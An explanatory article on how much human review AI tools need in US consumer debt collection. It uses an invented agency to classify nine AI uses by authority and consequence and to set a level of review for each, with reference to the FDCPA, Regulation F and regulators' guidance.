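# How much human review AI needs in consumer debt collection

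## What does AI do in debt collection, and who checks it?

Debt collectors recover money that people have failed to pay on time, such as credit card balances, personal loans, medical bills and phone contracts. US household debt stood at $18.8 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and about 5% of consumers had an outside collector's account on their credit report, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in *AI in Debt Collection*, a guide from HES FinTech, which sells collection software. Collectors now use artificial intelligence (AI) for jobs ranging from writing up a phone call to choosing whom to sue. Having an employee check every output uses up much of the time the software saves, but an uncaught error can leave a consumer paying money they do not owe. How much checking each use needs depends on how far its output takes effect without a person's judgement and how much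 harm a mistake could do.

### From a missed payment to a lawsuit

When a payment is late, the creditor's own staff first send reminders, then call, and often offer to spread the overdue amount over several payments. Many borrowers catch up at this stage because they had only forgotten or were short of cash for a month. If the debt stays unpaid, the creditor eventually charges it off, which means it stops counting the balance as an asset and records a loss. Federal banking regulators set that point at 180 days past due for credit cards and 120 days for most instalment loans. The consumer still owes the money after charge-off.

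The creditor can then place the account with a collection agency, which usually works for a share of what it recovers. It can also sell the account to a debt buyer, which then owns the debt and either collects it or hires an agency. Whoever owns the debt may sue. If the consumer does not answer the lawsuit, the court will often enter a default judgment, and in most states a judgment allows the owner to take part of the consumer's wages or bank balance. An account may pass through several agencies and more than one buyer before it reaches a court.

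Debt records become less reliable with each handover because the new holder or collector gets a data file and seldom the whole history. The file typically holds a name, a last known address, a balance and a few dates, but may leave out the contract, the monthly statements and the notes of earlier calls. It can also miss later changes, as when the consumer moves, pays the previous holder, or disputes the debt with a collector whose notes are never passed on. Old debt sells for so little that buyers have little money to correct the records. The forum post *Credit card debt collection* puts the median defaulted card debt at $500 to $1,000, and the price of debts a few months delinquent at about 5 cents on the dollar, sold in packets of thousands. A buyer would therefore pay $25 to $50 for the median account, about the cost of an hour or two of a clerk's time. These are one writer's estimates,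 but even at several times that price there would be little money for corrections.

Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, are consistent with this. HES FinTech counts roughly 387,400 about debt collection in 2025. The most common allegation every year since 2013 has been that a collector tried to collect a debt the consumer did not owe. HES FinTech interprets this stable ranking as a sign of bad data more than bad conduct. It says the usual causes are a payment that was never credited to the balance, a settled account still in the queue, and a file linked to the wrong person. Complaints are only allegations, and HES FinTech has a commercial interest because it sells software. Still, an AI system that drafts letters or places calls from a file with an error will repeat that error to everyone it contacts.

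### The duties that a mistake can breach

The main federal law is the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) of 1977. Regulation F, a CFPB rule in force since 2021, spells out how it applies to calls, emails and texts. Both bind collection agencies, most debt buyers and law firms that regularly collect consumer debts. Creditors that collect their own debts in their own name mostly fall outside them. Five duties matter most for AI:

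- A collector must send a validation notice with its first communication or within five days of it. The notice names the creditor, itemises the debt and explains how to dispute it.
- If the consumer disputes the debt in writing within the validation period (30 days from receipt of the notice), the collector must stop collecting the disputed amount until it has sent verification.
- Regulation F presumes a violation when a collector calls more than seven times in seven days about one debt, or calls within seven days after a conversation about it. Collectors must also avoid times and places that they know to be inconvenient, and the law presumes that this covers any hour before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. where the consumer is.
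- A written request to stop contact, or a written refusal to pay, ends nearly all communication. The collector may still confirm that it is stopping, or give notice of a specific step such as a lawsuit. Consumers can also rule out a single channel, such as text messages, without putting the request in writing.
- A collector may not make false, deceptive or misleading statements. A wrong balance counts, and so does a threat to sue that the collector does not mean to carry out.

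Some cities go further. HES FinTech reports that New York City has capped contact at three attempts in seven days since September 1, 2026, with calls, texts and emails combined.

Several of these duties begin when a consumer says or writes something, and consumers do not speak in legal terms. An article in the National Law Review reports the views of John McNamara, a former CFPB official who helped develop Regulation F and now works for Avtal, which sells AI tools to agencies. He gives the example of a colourful remark that amounts to a refusal to pay, which software may miss even though an experienced collector would recognise it at once.

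### Nine uses at one agency

Larkfield Recovery is an invented agency, though its tools resemble ones on the market. Its 60 collectors work in five teams for two card issuers and a hospital group, and they have about 2,000 phone conversations a day. The agency uses AI in nine ways.

A scoring model orders the call queue before collectors start dialing. It estimates each account's chance of payment from past payments and responses to earlier contact, and puts the accounts with the highest expected recovery first. The older method sorted accounts by days past due and balance, but HES FinTech points out that neither figure shows whether the borrower can pay. But the model has less training data on people the agency tried less hard to reach, so a group that collectors neglected in the past can look like a group that does not pay.

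During the call, software transcribes the conversation live and checks it against rules and approved wording. If the collector misses a disclosure or the consumer mentions a lost job, a suggested sentence appears on the collector's screen. Manny Plasencia of TransUnion, a credit bureau that sells data and analytics to collectors, argues for such guardrails, saying that quality review after the call often comes too late. When the call ends, a language model summarizes the transcript for the account file. Overnight, compliance monitoring software checks the day's recordings and flags calls that may contain a threat, a missing disclosure or an ignored request to stop calling.

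When a consumer disputes a debt in writing, a language model drafts a reply from the consumer's letter and the account file. If a consumer cannot pay in full, another model proposes a payment plan or a reduced lump sum, within limits the creditor has set. McNamara counts payment-plan and settlement tools among the less risky uses because they generally analyse information and do not deal with the consumer directly. That reasoning applies only if a collector, rather than the model, deals with the consumer. *How AI Is Transforming Debt Collection*, published by the collection agency The Kaplan Group, describes "virtual negotiators" that set up plans and agree to reduced balances with no employee involved.

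Larkfield also has two tools that converse with consumers. An inbound chatbot on its payment website answers questions about balances, takes payments and passes harder requests to a collector. An outbound voice agent, software that talks with consumers by phone, places calls, checks that it has reached the right person, gives the account details and can negotiate. It must keep within the limits on call times and frequency. Voice software can also answer calls. TrueAccord's *How AI Can Make Third-Party Collections More Consumer-Centric*, from a collector's own blog, describes inbound voice software as a tool for verifying callers, routing them and handling routine requests.

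The ninth use is choosing which accounts to take to court. A model uses the balance, the age of the debt and signs of employment to rank accounts by how much a judgment would probably bring in after court costs. Each month it produces a list for Larkfield's attorney.

### How many collectors use AI

The best-known adoption figures are very high, but they seem to count interest as well as use. They come from TransUnion's seventh annual survey, which covered more than 200 collection professionals. The Kaplan Group reports the results as 49% of firms using AI or machine learning in 2023, 73% in 2024 and 93% in 2025, with 7% in 2025 having no plans to. Since the 2025 shares add up to 100%, with no separate group for firms that plan to use AI but haven't started, the 93% probably includes firms that are still looking. A notice from RMAI, a trade association for debt buyers and other collection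 firms, similarly puts the share of organisations "adopting or exploring" AI at nearly 95%. Domino, in *Transforming Recovery Rates with Debt Collection AI Innovation*, cites older figures in which far fewer companies were investing in AI, 11% in 2023 and 18% in 2024.

The same caution applies to figures on virtual negotiators. The Kaplan Group puts their use at 64% of the industry in 2025, up 35 percentage points in a year. TransUnion's *Debt Collection Industry Annual Report* (2025) reports that more than 98% of organisations offer some form of self-service, but that can mean just a web page that takes card payments.

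The figures were much lower in two 2026 surveys about narrower practices. The trade news site AccountsRecovery.net polled its readers between February and April for *The Digital Communications Pulse Report* (2026). About 21% of those who answered the question let automated or AI-driven tools choose the channel for contacting a consumer, 34% chose it by the age or stage of the debt, and 30% followed a fixed sequence whatever the consumer did. One respondent explained the hesitation: "My attorney is stating that lawsuits could be very substantial if we utilize AI." In a survey of 74 industry leaders and practitioners by the software company Tratta (2026), fewer than 7% of organisations used advanced models or controlled testing to make decisions, and consumers still completed 54% of payments on calls with live agents.

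Neither sample is representative. The AccountsRecovery.net respondents chose to take part, the published report does not give their number, and a contact-centre vendor sponsored the work. But both surveys found that software guides decisions at a minority of firms, and their results make it likely that many of the 93% have not decided how their staff will check it. TransUnion has opened its 2026 survey to respondents, according to the National Creditors Bar Association's *Participate in the Survey Today!*.

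### Who can review

At Larkfield, the collector is closest to most of the AI's outputs and, just after a call, can see within seconds that a summary has left out a dispute. But collectors also have a queue waiting and a bonus that depends on money collected, neither of which encourages slow reading. Each team leader supervises twelve collectors, takes over difficult calls and approves exceptions, such as a settlement below the creditor's usual floor. Quality assurance analysts listen to call recordings and score them against a checklist. The compliance officer writes the rules behind that checklist, handles complaints, answers to creditors and regulators, and can switch a tool off. The attorney judges whether the owner of a debt could prove it in court, and signs the papers that start a lawsuit.

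| AI use | Who can check a single output | What that person checks it against |
|---|---|---|
| Call summaries | Collector who held the call | Memory of the call, or the recording |
| Queue scores | Nobody, usefully | Only payments across many accounts |
| Compliance monitoring | Quality assurance analyst | The recording |
| Live prompts | Collector, then quality assurance | Approved wording and the call itself |
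| Dispute replies | Trained collector or compliance officer | The consumer's letter and the creditor's documents |
| Plan and settlement offers | Collector or team leader | The creditor's limits and the consumer's budget |
| Inbound chatbot | Quality assurance analyst | The transcript and the account file |
| Outbound voice agent | Team leader during the call, quality assurance after it | The live audio or the recording |
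| Lawsuit selection | Attorney | The contract, payment records, address and time limit for suing |

All of them are short of time. Larkfield has four quality assurance analysts. If listening to a call and scoring it takes 15 minutes, one analyst can review 28 calls in a seven-hour day, and all four can review 112 of the 2,000, or under 6%. McNamara says that agencies have historically monitored only a small percentage of their contacts, and that AI could analyse virtually all of them. That is a gain, but the analysts now spend their day on the calls that the software flagged. Unless they also check some unflagged calls, nobody hears the bad ones that the software passed.

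In the National Law Review article, McNamara advises that experienced staff review AI outputs more often where the risk is higher. Few people in the industry would disagree, but it is hard to say which risks are higher, and by how much, across nine quite different tools.

### Checking an output and testing a system

An analyst can check a call summary against its recording, but one comparison won't show whether the tool leaves out disputes more often when the caller has a strong accent. That pattern shows up only across hundreds of calls. To find it, the agency has to test the tool on calls for which people have already written correct summaries, count the errors, and break the count down by type of call and type of consumer.

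Queue scores can only be checked across many accounts. If the model gives an account a 30% chance of payment and the consumer pays, that doesn't make the score wrong. The agency can take 1,000 accounts that scored close to 30% and see whether about 300 of them pay, then repeat the check separately for hospital bills and card debts.

Even when a tool tests well, its individual outputs still need checking. Suppose Larkfield's summary tool gets 99% of calls right. On 2,000 calls a day, it would put about 20 wrong notes into account files, and the test wouldn't show which ones. If one of those notes omits a consumer's request not to be called at work, the next collector to open the file may well call her there.

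Some testing has to come before launch. Domino, who writes for the consultancy Bridgeforce, advises trying a new tool in a controlled setting, where it can do no harm, before a wide rollout. HES FinTech suggests running a model in parallel with the current process on one segment of accounts and comparing recovery and cost. The comparison should also include errors and complaints, since a tool can raise recoveries by pressing people who owe nothing. A test result applies only to the software version and kind of accounts tested, so a vendor's update or a new creditor's portfolio is a reason to test again.

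## Does the system inform, recommend, decide or act?

An AI output's authority is how far it takes effect without a person's judgement, and it comes in four classes:

- A system *informs* when it supplies facts, summaries or scores, and a person works out what to do. A call summary informs the next collector who opens the file.
- It *recommends* when it proposes a specific step, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. A drafted reply to a dispute is a recommendation.
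- It *decides* when it settles the outcome of a case, and people or other software carry it out. If a model turned down a request for a payment plan and a collector merely read out the answer, the model would have decided.
- It *acts* when it carries out a step in the world itself, such as calling a consumer or taking a payment.

The person in these definitions works for the agency or its client and can look at the account. The consumer does not count, because she cannot see the file and may not know that an answer is wrong. So when Larkfield's chatbot tells a consumer that she owes $840, it has acted, even though it only gave a figure. The person must also judge the particular case. If a creditor caps settlement discounts at 40% and the model offers a consumer 35%, the cap doesn't mean that anyone has reviewed her case.

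How much authority a system has is also separate from how much harm it can do. A chatbot that gives out the office's opening hours acts, but it does very little harm if it gets them wrong.

### An older model of automation

The closest precedent for these classes comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that machines can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. At Larkfield, software acquires information when it transcribes a call and analyses it when it estimates an account's chance of payment. It selects a decision when it picks a payment plan, and implements an action when it dials a number.

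Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the middle of the range, the computer suggests one option, or acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea of such a range to an earlier ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

The two schemes do not match one to one. Information acquisition and analysis both fall under *inform*. A live transcript, for example, almost fully automates acquisition but has the lowest authority, because nothing happens until someone reads it. Decision selection counts as *recommend* where a person must agree and *decide* where the outcome stands without that agreement. Automated implementation is not always an *act*. If the compliance officer reads and approves a dispute reply, the software that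 posts it adds no authority, since a person has already judged that letter.

The two schemes also have different purposes. Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge automation first by its effects on the people operating it, such as their workload and attention, and only then by its reliability and the severity of bad outcomes. In collections, the person harmed by an error is usually the consumer, who doesn't operate the system, and that is a good reason to sort by how far an output gets on its own. The older scheme is still better for tracing faults, because it separates a summary based on a wrong transcript (acquisition) from one that misstates a correct transcript (analysis).

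### A newer scale built around the user

Several recent scales rate AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and a consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

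Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design choice, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned that into a procedure at ExxonMobil, with separate ratings for what an agent can do and what the company allows it to do. They write that between the second and third permitted levels, "failures become actions rather than advice". A vendor's demonstration shows a collections manager only what the agent can do, so the agency still has to decide what to allow.

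Feng's scale suits tools that employees use, but it can mislead when the user is a consumer. It defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which on Larkfield's payment website is the consumer. If the chatbot asks her to confirm a $200 payment before charging her card, she counts as the approver. The scale then places the chatbot one level below full autonomy, even though no employee has seen the transaction and the chatbot falls under "act" in the four classes.

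The same label can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium, lists a scale on which level 2, "AI as a consultant", means software that contributes only when a person calls on it. At level 3 on Feng's scale, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. A buyer who is told that a product is "level 3" learns very little without knowing which scale the vendor means.

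### A test by effect

Product descriptions are an equally poor guide. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at employers who used automated tools in hiring. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making the decisions in practice. A manager can avoid that mistake by asking five questions about what happens to the software's output.

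1. What happens if nobody intervenes? If the output just waits, the system informs or recommends. If the outcome stands, it decides, and if something reaches the consumer, it acts. Doing nothing about an account also counts as an outcome.
2. Who can stop it? The answer should be a named role with the power to say no, and someone in that role should be on shift.
3. How long do they have? The time available per case has to cover the checking that the case needs.
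4. What else can they see? A reviewer who sees only the output can judge whether it reads well, but needs the letter, the recording or the account file to judge whether it is right.
5. How often do they depart from the output? The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, gives a first idea of whether anyone is exercising judgement.

The answer to question 1 gives a provisional class, which the other answers can raise but not lower. A tool described as informing or recommending counts as deciding if nobody can stop it, or if its reviewers have no time to examine its output or nothing to compare it with. It also counts as deciding if reviewers almost never overrule it, unless the agency can show that they would notice an error.

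Suppose the model's monthly list of accounts to sue has 300 entries and Larkfield's attorney has set aside four hours to review it. Nobody can check a file in the 48 seconds that allows for each account, so the model is deciding whom to sue and the attorney carries out the decision by signing. If the list had 30 accounts, the attorney would have eight minutes for each and could strike out the weak ones, so the same model would be recommending.

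### One product, several functions

A manager can apply the test only to something that takes effect in one way, and most products take effect in several. FF News' *AKUVO Advances Intelligent Collections with Two New AI Capabilities* (2026) describes two tools that the software company AKUVO announced that year. The Collector Assistant answers collectors' questions about an account (inform) and suggests what to do about it (recommend). The Virtual Collector is a chatbot for borrowers that takes payments, records promises to pay and reasons for falling behind, and offers guidance on other options, all within limits set by the lender's policy. Those limits, like the creditor's 40% cap, narrow what the system can do without stopping it from acting.

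Larkfield's own chatbot has at least three functions: quoting balances, taking payments, and choosing which requests to pass to a collector. The first two are acts, but they need different checks. If an analyst finds a wrong balance in the next day's transcripts, someone can write to the consumer to correct it, but by then a payment may have left her overdrawn. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, put payments in the top level of their scale of what a system can affect, alongside final filings, because they are costly to undo. They also note that whether a step can be undone depends on the step itself, regardless of who authorises it. So when the consumer clicks "confirm", she authorises the payment, but her click doesn't correct a wrong balance.

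Routing is easy to overlook because it produces nothing that anyone reads. If a consumer types "I never had this card" and the chatbot treats the message as a question about her balance, the chatbot has decided that her dispute will not reach a person.

It is better to give each function of Larkfield's chatbot its own class. If the whole chatbot had one class, Larkfield would either have an employee approve every routine answer or let payments go through with only a spot check. When a contract or inventory has room for only one class, the agency should enter the highest.

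| AI use | Class at Larkfield | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call summaries | Inform | The next collector reads the note and works out what to do. If software sets a do-not-call flag from the note, that function decides. |
| Queue scores | Decide | Collectors call in score order, and nobody reviews the accounts they do not reach. |
| Compliance monitoring | Inform for flagged calls, decide for the rest | An analyst listens to a flagged call before judging it. An unflagged call normally passes unheard. |
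| Live prompts | Recommend | The collector can use, change or skip the suggested sentence, as long as skipping it carries no penalty. |
| Dispute replies | Recommend | No letter goes out until a trained collector or the compliance officer has approved it. |
| Plan and settlement offers | Recommend to a collector, act through the voice agent | A collector can change the offer before making it. The voice agent makes it directly to the consumer. |
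| Inbound chatbot | Act for answers and payments, decide for routing | Answers and charges reach the consumer at once, and the chatbot settles who gets a collector. |
| Outbound voice agent | Act | It dials, speaks and negotiates. A team leader can take over only once the call is under way. |
| Lawsuit selection | Recommend | The attorney checks each file and can strike it out. If the list is too long for that, the model decides. |

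Some of these placements are debatable. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What is ADM?* (2026), uses meeting summaries as an example of AI that will rarely affect anyone significantly. A call summary in collections is more likely to have a significant effect, because the next collector may have no other record of what the consumer said. It remains in the lowest class as long as a person reads it before any action is taken.

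### The accounts that nobody calls

When collectors can't call every account in the queue, the queue score determines which accounts get no call. Suppose 30,000 accounts are in the queue each morning and the 60 collectors can dial 12,000 of them. The other 18,000 get no call, and since scores change little overnight, many of them will miss out again the next day. Many collectors would object to the class for queue scores, saying that they use the score only to decide where to start and conduct the call however they like. This is true of the calls they make, but no employee looked at the other 18,000 accounts and chose to leave them.

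The ICO found the same thing in a hiring case study, where a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, and says that human involvement has to extend to every candidate, including those with low scores. UK data protection law does not govern how a US agency ranks its accounts, but in both cases a person gives real attention only to the top of the list, and the software determines what happens at the bottom.

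A fair objection is that any ranking puts some accounts last. When collectors sorted accounts by balance and days past due, small recent debts also went uncalled, and nobody said a machine was making decisions. The test by effect would class that sorting rule as *decide* too. But a manager chose the rule and could say in advance whom it would leave out, whereas an agency using a scoring model may not know.

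Some consumers will be glad not to be called, but others will miss a settlement offer or hear nothing until their account is on the lawsuit list. Larkfield could reduce the model's authority by requiring a call attempt on every account within 30 days, whatever its score, unless the consumer has asked for no contact. The model would then decide only the order of the calls.

### Prompts that collectors cannot afford to ignore

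A live prompt is a recommendation only while the collector is free to skip it. Suppose a consumer says her brother has lost his job, and the software suggests the sentence meant for consumers who have lost their own jobs. The collector notices the mistake and ignores the prompt. But if the call scorecard grades collectors on following prompts, and two low scores mean a written warning, the collector will soon read out whatever appears on the screen, and the software then decides what the consumer hears.

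*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a design principle that overriding a system must not harm a person's career. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) relayed similar advice from the UK regulator, that reviewers need the authority to override an output and the confidence that they won't be penalised for it.

An agency can still discipline a collector who leaves out a legally required disclosure, because it is enforcing a rule that the compliance officer wrote and the prompt is only a reminder. Larkfield should therefore class these reminders separately from suggestions. For suggestions, the scorecard could record whether the collector was right to skip the prompt on that call, which an analyst can judge from the recording.

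### When to class a function again

A class describes a function as it was when someone assessed it. Feng and his co-authors propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. A new tool or a changed environment would invalidate the certificate, though a minor update could go through a quicker renewal. Larkfield can do much the same internally if the compliance officer records the software version, the system's permissions, the approval steps and the current override rate next to each class. A change in any of these is a reason to repeat the test.

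Vendor updates are the easiest changes to miss, because the agency may not have asked for them. An update to the dispute tool might add a setting that sends any draft nobody has touched for 24 hours. With that setting on, the tool acts, and letters can go out unread during a busy week.

Deciding whether a new permission matters takes a little judgement. Safin and Balta note that an extra tool matters only if it widens what the system can accomplish. A second card processor changes nothing important, but the power to waive a fee or move a due date creates a new function for the agency to classify.

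Approval steps tend to disappear when work piles up. A team leader with a backlog might let collectors' settlement offers go out unapproved if they are within the creditor's limits. Sometimes the vendor suggests that the system instead pause and refer a case to a person when its confidence is low. Safin and Balta call this escalation and distinguish it from a checkpoint, where the process always stops for a person. Escalation can work well when cases vary a lot in difficulty. But the system then selects which cases a person sees, and it decides or acts on all the others, including those it gets wrong with high confidence.

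The override rate can fall with no change to the software or the procedure. If collectors changed 12% of proposed payment plans in January and 1% in June, either the plans got better or the collectors stopped reading them.

### What 99% acceptance can mean

Suppose collectors now accept 99% of the plans. Under the 2019 advice, this would be a warning sign, because reviewers who routinely agree and cannot show that they really assessed the output may leave the decision effectively automated. But a good system would produce the same figure. If 99 plans in 100 are right, a careful collector should accept 99 of them, and an agency that demanded more overrides would only get pointless ones.

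The objection is correct because, leaving aside unnecessary overrides, the override rate equals the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch. If collectors override 10 of 1,000 plans, the override rate is 1% whether 10 plans were wrong and they caught them all, or 50 were wrong and they caught one in five. In the second case, 40 bad plans went to consumers.

To tell the two apart, the agency has to measure the catch rate by planting errors. Over a month, Larkfield could mix 50 faulty plans into the ordinary flow, for example with instalments larger than the budget on file allows. If a collector accepted one, a team leader would withdraw it before the consumer heard of it. If collectors stop 45 of the 50, they catch about 90% of errors, and the 10 real overrides imply about 11 bad plans in the 1,000, of which one got through. The tool is then recommending, and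 nearly all its recommendations are sound. If collectors stop only 10, the tool is deciding, even if the procedure manual describes its role differently.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, warns that planted errors can overstate how many errors reviewers detect. A $900 instalment for a consumer with $200 to spare is easier to spot than a plan that overlooks a rent increase she mentioned two calls ago. Larkfield should model its planted errors on mistakes from past complaints. It should also have a second person recheck some of the plans that collectors accepted, since any real errors the collectors missed will be among those plans.

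## How do authority and consequence set the level of review?

The level of review has to depend on *consequence* as well as authority. Consequence is the harm an error could do to the consumer and the firm. It depends on how severe and reversible the harm is, how many accounts one fault can affect, and how likely anyone is to notice. If Larkfield assigned its reviewers by authority alone, they would read automatic emails before call notes, because an email reaches the consumer without anyone's approval and a note only informs. But many automatic emails can do almost no harm, and a note missing one sentence can lead the agency to break the law.

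### A reminder and a call note

Suppose Larkfield emails consumers on payment plans two days before each instalment. The compliance officer wrote the message, which contains only a payment reminder and a link to the account. Fixed rules in the software enforce the limits on hours and number of contacts, and each consumer has confirmed her email address. A model picks the time of day. No employee sees an email before it goes out, so the system acts on its own, but the worst the model can do is pick a time when the consumer won't read it. Occasionally checking a few dozen of these emails is enough.

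The level of review depends heavily on whether the consumer's address has been confirmed. An email to an old address could reveal the debt to a stranger, which the FDCPA generally forbids and no correction can undo.

Suppose a consumer says on a phone call that she has lost her job and can't pay this month. Just before hanging up, she adds, "And I dispute this debt. I sent that sofa back." The model summarizes the call as "Lost job, cannot pay now, call again in two weeks." Everything in the summary is true, but it leaves out the dispute.

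Because she disputed the debt orally rather than in writing, she has not triggered the agency's duty to pause collection until it sends verification. But the FDCPA also forbids a collector to pass on credit information that it knows or should know is false, which expressly includes failing to say that a disputed debt is disputed. This rule does not require the dispute to be in writing. If Larkfield reports the account to a credit bureau at the end of the month without marking it as disputed, it will probably have broken the law, because its own collector heard her dispute the debt.

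Nobody is likely to catch the omission in time. The consumer can't see the note, and the next collector has no reason to play the recording. The compliance monitoring software checks calls for threats and missing disclosures, and the collector did nothing wrong on this call.

### Rating the consequence

Larkfield can rate each function with six questions. The highest answer to any of them is the rating.

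| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: what could the consumer lose? | A few minutes, or a short wait | Money or time that she could make good within a month | Essential income, or a legal right |
| Reversibility: what would put it right? | One message | A refund, or corrections to several records | Nothing would fully restore her position |
| Scale: how many consumers could one fault harm before someone stops it? | Fewer than 10 | 10 to 100 | More than 100 |
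| Legal sensitivity: could an error break the law? | Fixed limits leave the AI no way to do so | Fixed wording or software would prevent most breaches | A single error could be a breach |
| Vulnerability: how much worse is it for someone ill, bereaved or short of money? | No worse | She would need help to sort it out | It could cost her food, housing or care |
| Notice: who would spot the error? | The consumer or an employee, the same day | Somebody, within about a month | Probably nobody until a complaint or lawsuit |

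The questions about scale and notice apply only to errors that would do the consumer more harm than a few lost minutes or a short wait. Without this limit, a clumsy greeting on 5,000 letters would get the highest rating.

Larkfield should rate each function as if no employee reviewed it. Fixed limits in the software can lower the rating, because they work the same way on a busy day. A promise that someone will read the output should not lower it, because the agency could then use the lower rating to justify reading less, removing the safeguard the rating depended on.

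The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) provides an official precedent for the rule that the worst answer governs. It tells state bodies to "apply the highest watermark" across the system, its data and the business process. An average would hide serious risks. On a three-point scale, five lows and one high average 1.3, which rounds to low even if the high means that nobody can undo the error.

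Larkfield's questions leave out how likely an error is. Other schemes include it, such as the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, which Australian government bodies use for AI and which combines five levels of likelihood with five of consequence. But before launch a collection agency can only guess at a tool's error rate, and even a low rate adds up over 2,000 conversations a day. Error rates are more useful after launch, when the agency can measure them and use them to decide how many outputs to sample.

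### Five levels of review

An agency can check AI output in five ways:

- In a *sample review*, a person checks a share of outputs after they have taken effect. This reveals patterns but comes too late for many of the consumers concerned.
- In an *exception review*, a person checks only the cases that meet stated triggers, such as an instalment above a set amount.
- With *approval before release*, no output takes effect until a person has checked it.
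- In a *human decision*, a person decides from the case file, with the AI output as one item of evidence at most.
- With *live takeover*, a person can step into a conversation while the AI is conducting it.

A person who approves a decision starts with the finished draft and looks for faults, while a person who makes the decision starts with the file and may not look at the draft at all.

Larkfield finds the level for each function by combining its authority with its consequence.

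| Authority | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Sample review | Sample review | Approval before release |
| Recommend | Sample review | Exception review | Approval before release |
| Decide | Sample review | Exception review | Human decision |
| Act | Sample review | Exception review, with live takeover in conversations | Human decision |

Exception review should always include a small sample of the cases that met no trigger, or nobody will learn what the triggers miss. In the recommend row, a collector already accepts, changes or rejects each output, so exception review there adds a second reviewer. Where the law requires more review than the grid does, the legal minimum applies.

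The agency should choose the level of review using the class a function would have without that review. Requiring a person to approve or make a decision takes authority away from the software. If a person must now decide something the software used to settle, the software only informs, but the agency shouldn't then use the inform row to justify a lighter check.

### The nine uses in the grid

The table splits some products into functions, as in the earlier classification, and treats routing by the chatbot and the voice agent together.

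| AI use | Consequence | Review | Reviewer and timing | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call summaries (inform) | High: a missing dispute can lead to a breach that nobody sees | Approval before release | Collector who held the call, before saving the note | Model's draft, final note, link to the recording |
| Queue scores (decide) | Low, if every account gets a call attempt within 30 days | Sample review | Quality assurance analyst, monthly | Longest waits, by type of debt |
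| Compliance monitoring, unflagged calls (decide) | Medium: a bad call goes uncorrected, though the consumer knows of it | Exception review | Quality assurance analyst, within a week of a complaint or an abrupt hang-up | Trigger, verdict, results of the random sample |
| Live prompts (recommend) | Medium: approved wording prevents most breaches | Exception review | Quality assurance analyst, next day, if a disclosure is missing | Prompt, collector's words, whether skipping it was right |
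| Dispute replies (recommend) | High: a wrong reply can defeat a valid dispute | Approval before release | Trained collector or compliance officer, before posting | Documents compared, changes made, approver |
| Plan and settlement offers through a collector (recommend) | Medium, or high if the consumer reports hardship | Exception review, or approval in hardship cases | Team leader, before the offer, if the instalment exceeds half of her spare income | Budget, proposed terms, final terms, reason for any change |
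| Chatbot answers and payments (act) | Medium: fixed software supplies the balance, and Larkfield can refund a payment | Exception review with live takeover | Collector during the chat, analyst the same day for payments over $500 | Transcript, balance shown, consumer's confirmation |
| Voice agent's calls and offers (act) | Medium while it keeps to approved wording, high if it composes its own statements about the debt | Exception review with live takeover, or human decision | Team leader during the call, analyst the next day | Recording, trigger, moment of any takeover |
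| Routing by the chatbot or voice agent (decide) | High: it can lose a dispute or a request for no contact | Human decision | Collector reads what the consumer said before Larkfield contacts her again | Consumer's words, collector's ruling, time |
| Lawsuit selection (recommend) | High: a judgment can take her wages | Human decision | Attorney, before signing | Contract, payments, address, time limit, reason to sue |

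For lawsuits, the attorney could approve the model's proposals under the grid alone. The table lists a human decision instead because court rules generally hold attorneys responsible for investigating the claims they sign. An analyst listens to every call that the monitoring software flags, so a false alarm only takes up her time.

A collector can check a call summary quickly. Before saving the note, she records whether the consumer disputed the debt, refused to pay, asked for no contact, or named a bad time or place for calls. Her answers set the flags on the account, even if the model's summary differs. At 20 seconds a call, the check takes each collector about 11 minutes a day. Phelps Dunbar's *Agentic AI* (2025), a law firm's guide for community banks, warns against relying too much on AI summaries of new regulations, and tells banks to keep links to the source material and log every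 output. A link from each note to the recording would let the next collector check a doubtful sentence without searching the whole call.

Limiting a tool sometimes takes an agency less work than reviewing it, as with queue scores. Without the 30-day rule, neglected accounts could go unnoticed for months, so the rating would be high. Under the grid, a person would then have to decide from the file whom to leave out, which nobody can do for 18,000 accounts a day. With the rule, the worst result is a call that comes some weeks later than it might have, so a monthly sample is enough.

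The evidence column matters because a reviewer's initials prove very little. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), made up of US state insurance regulators, has drafted questions for examiners reviewing insurers' use of AI. According to The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), examiners would consider whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse a decision and the qualifications to evaluate the tool, and whether documents show that overrides happen. Keeping each draft, its final version and the reason for each change would let Larkfield answer most of these questions from its own files.

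### Is analysis safer than conversation?

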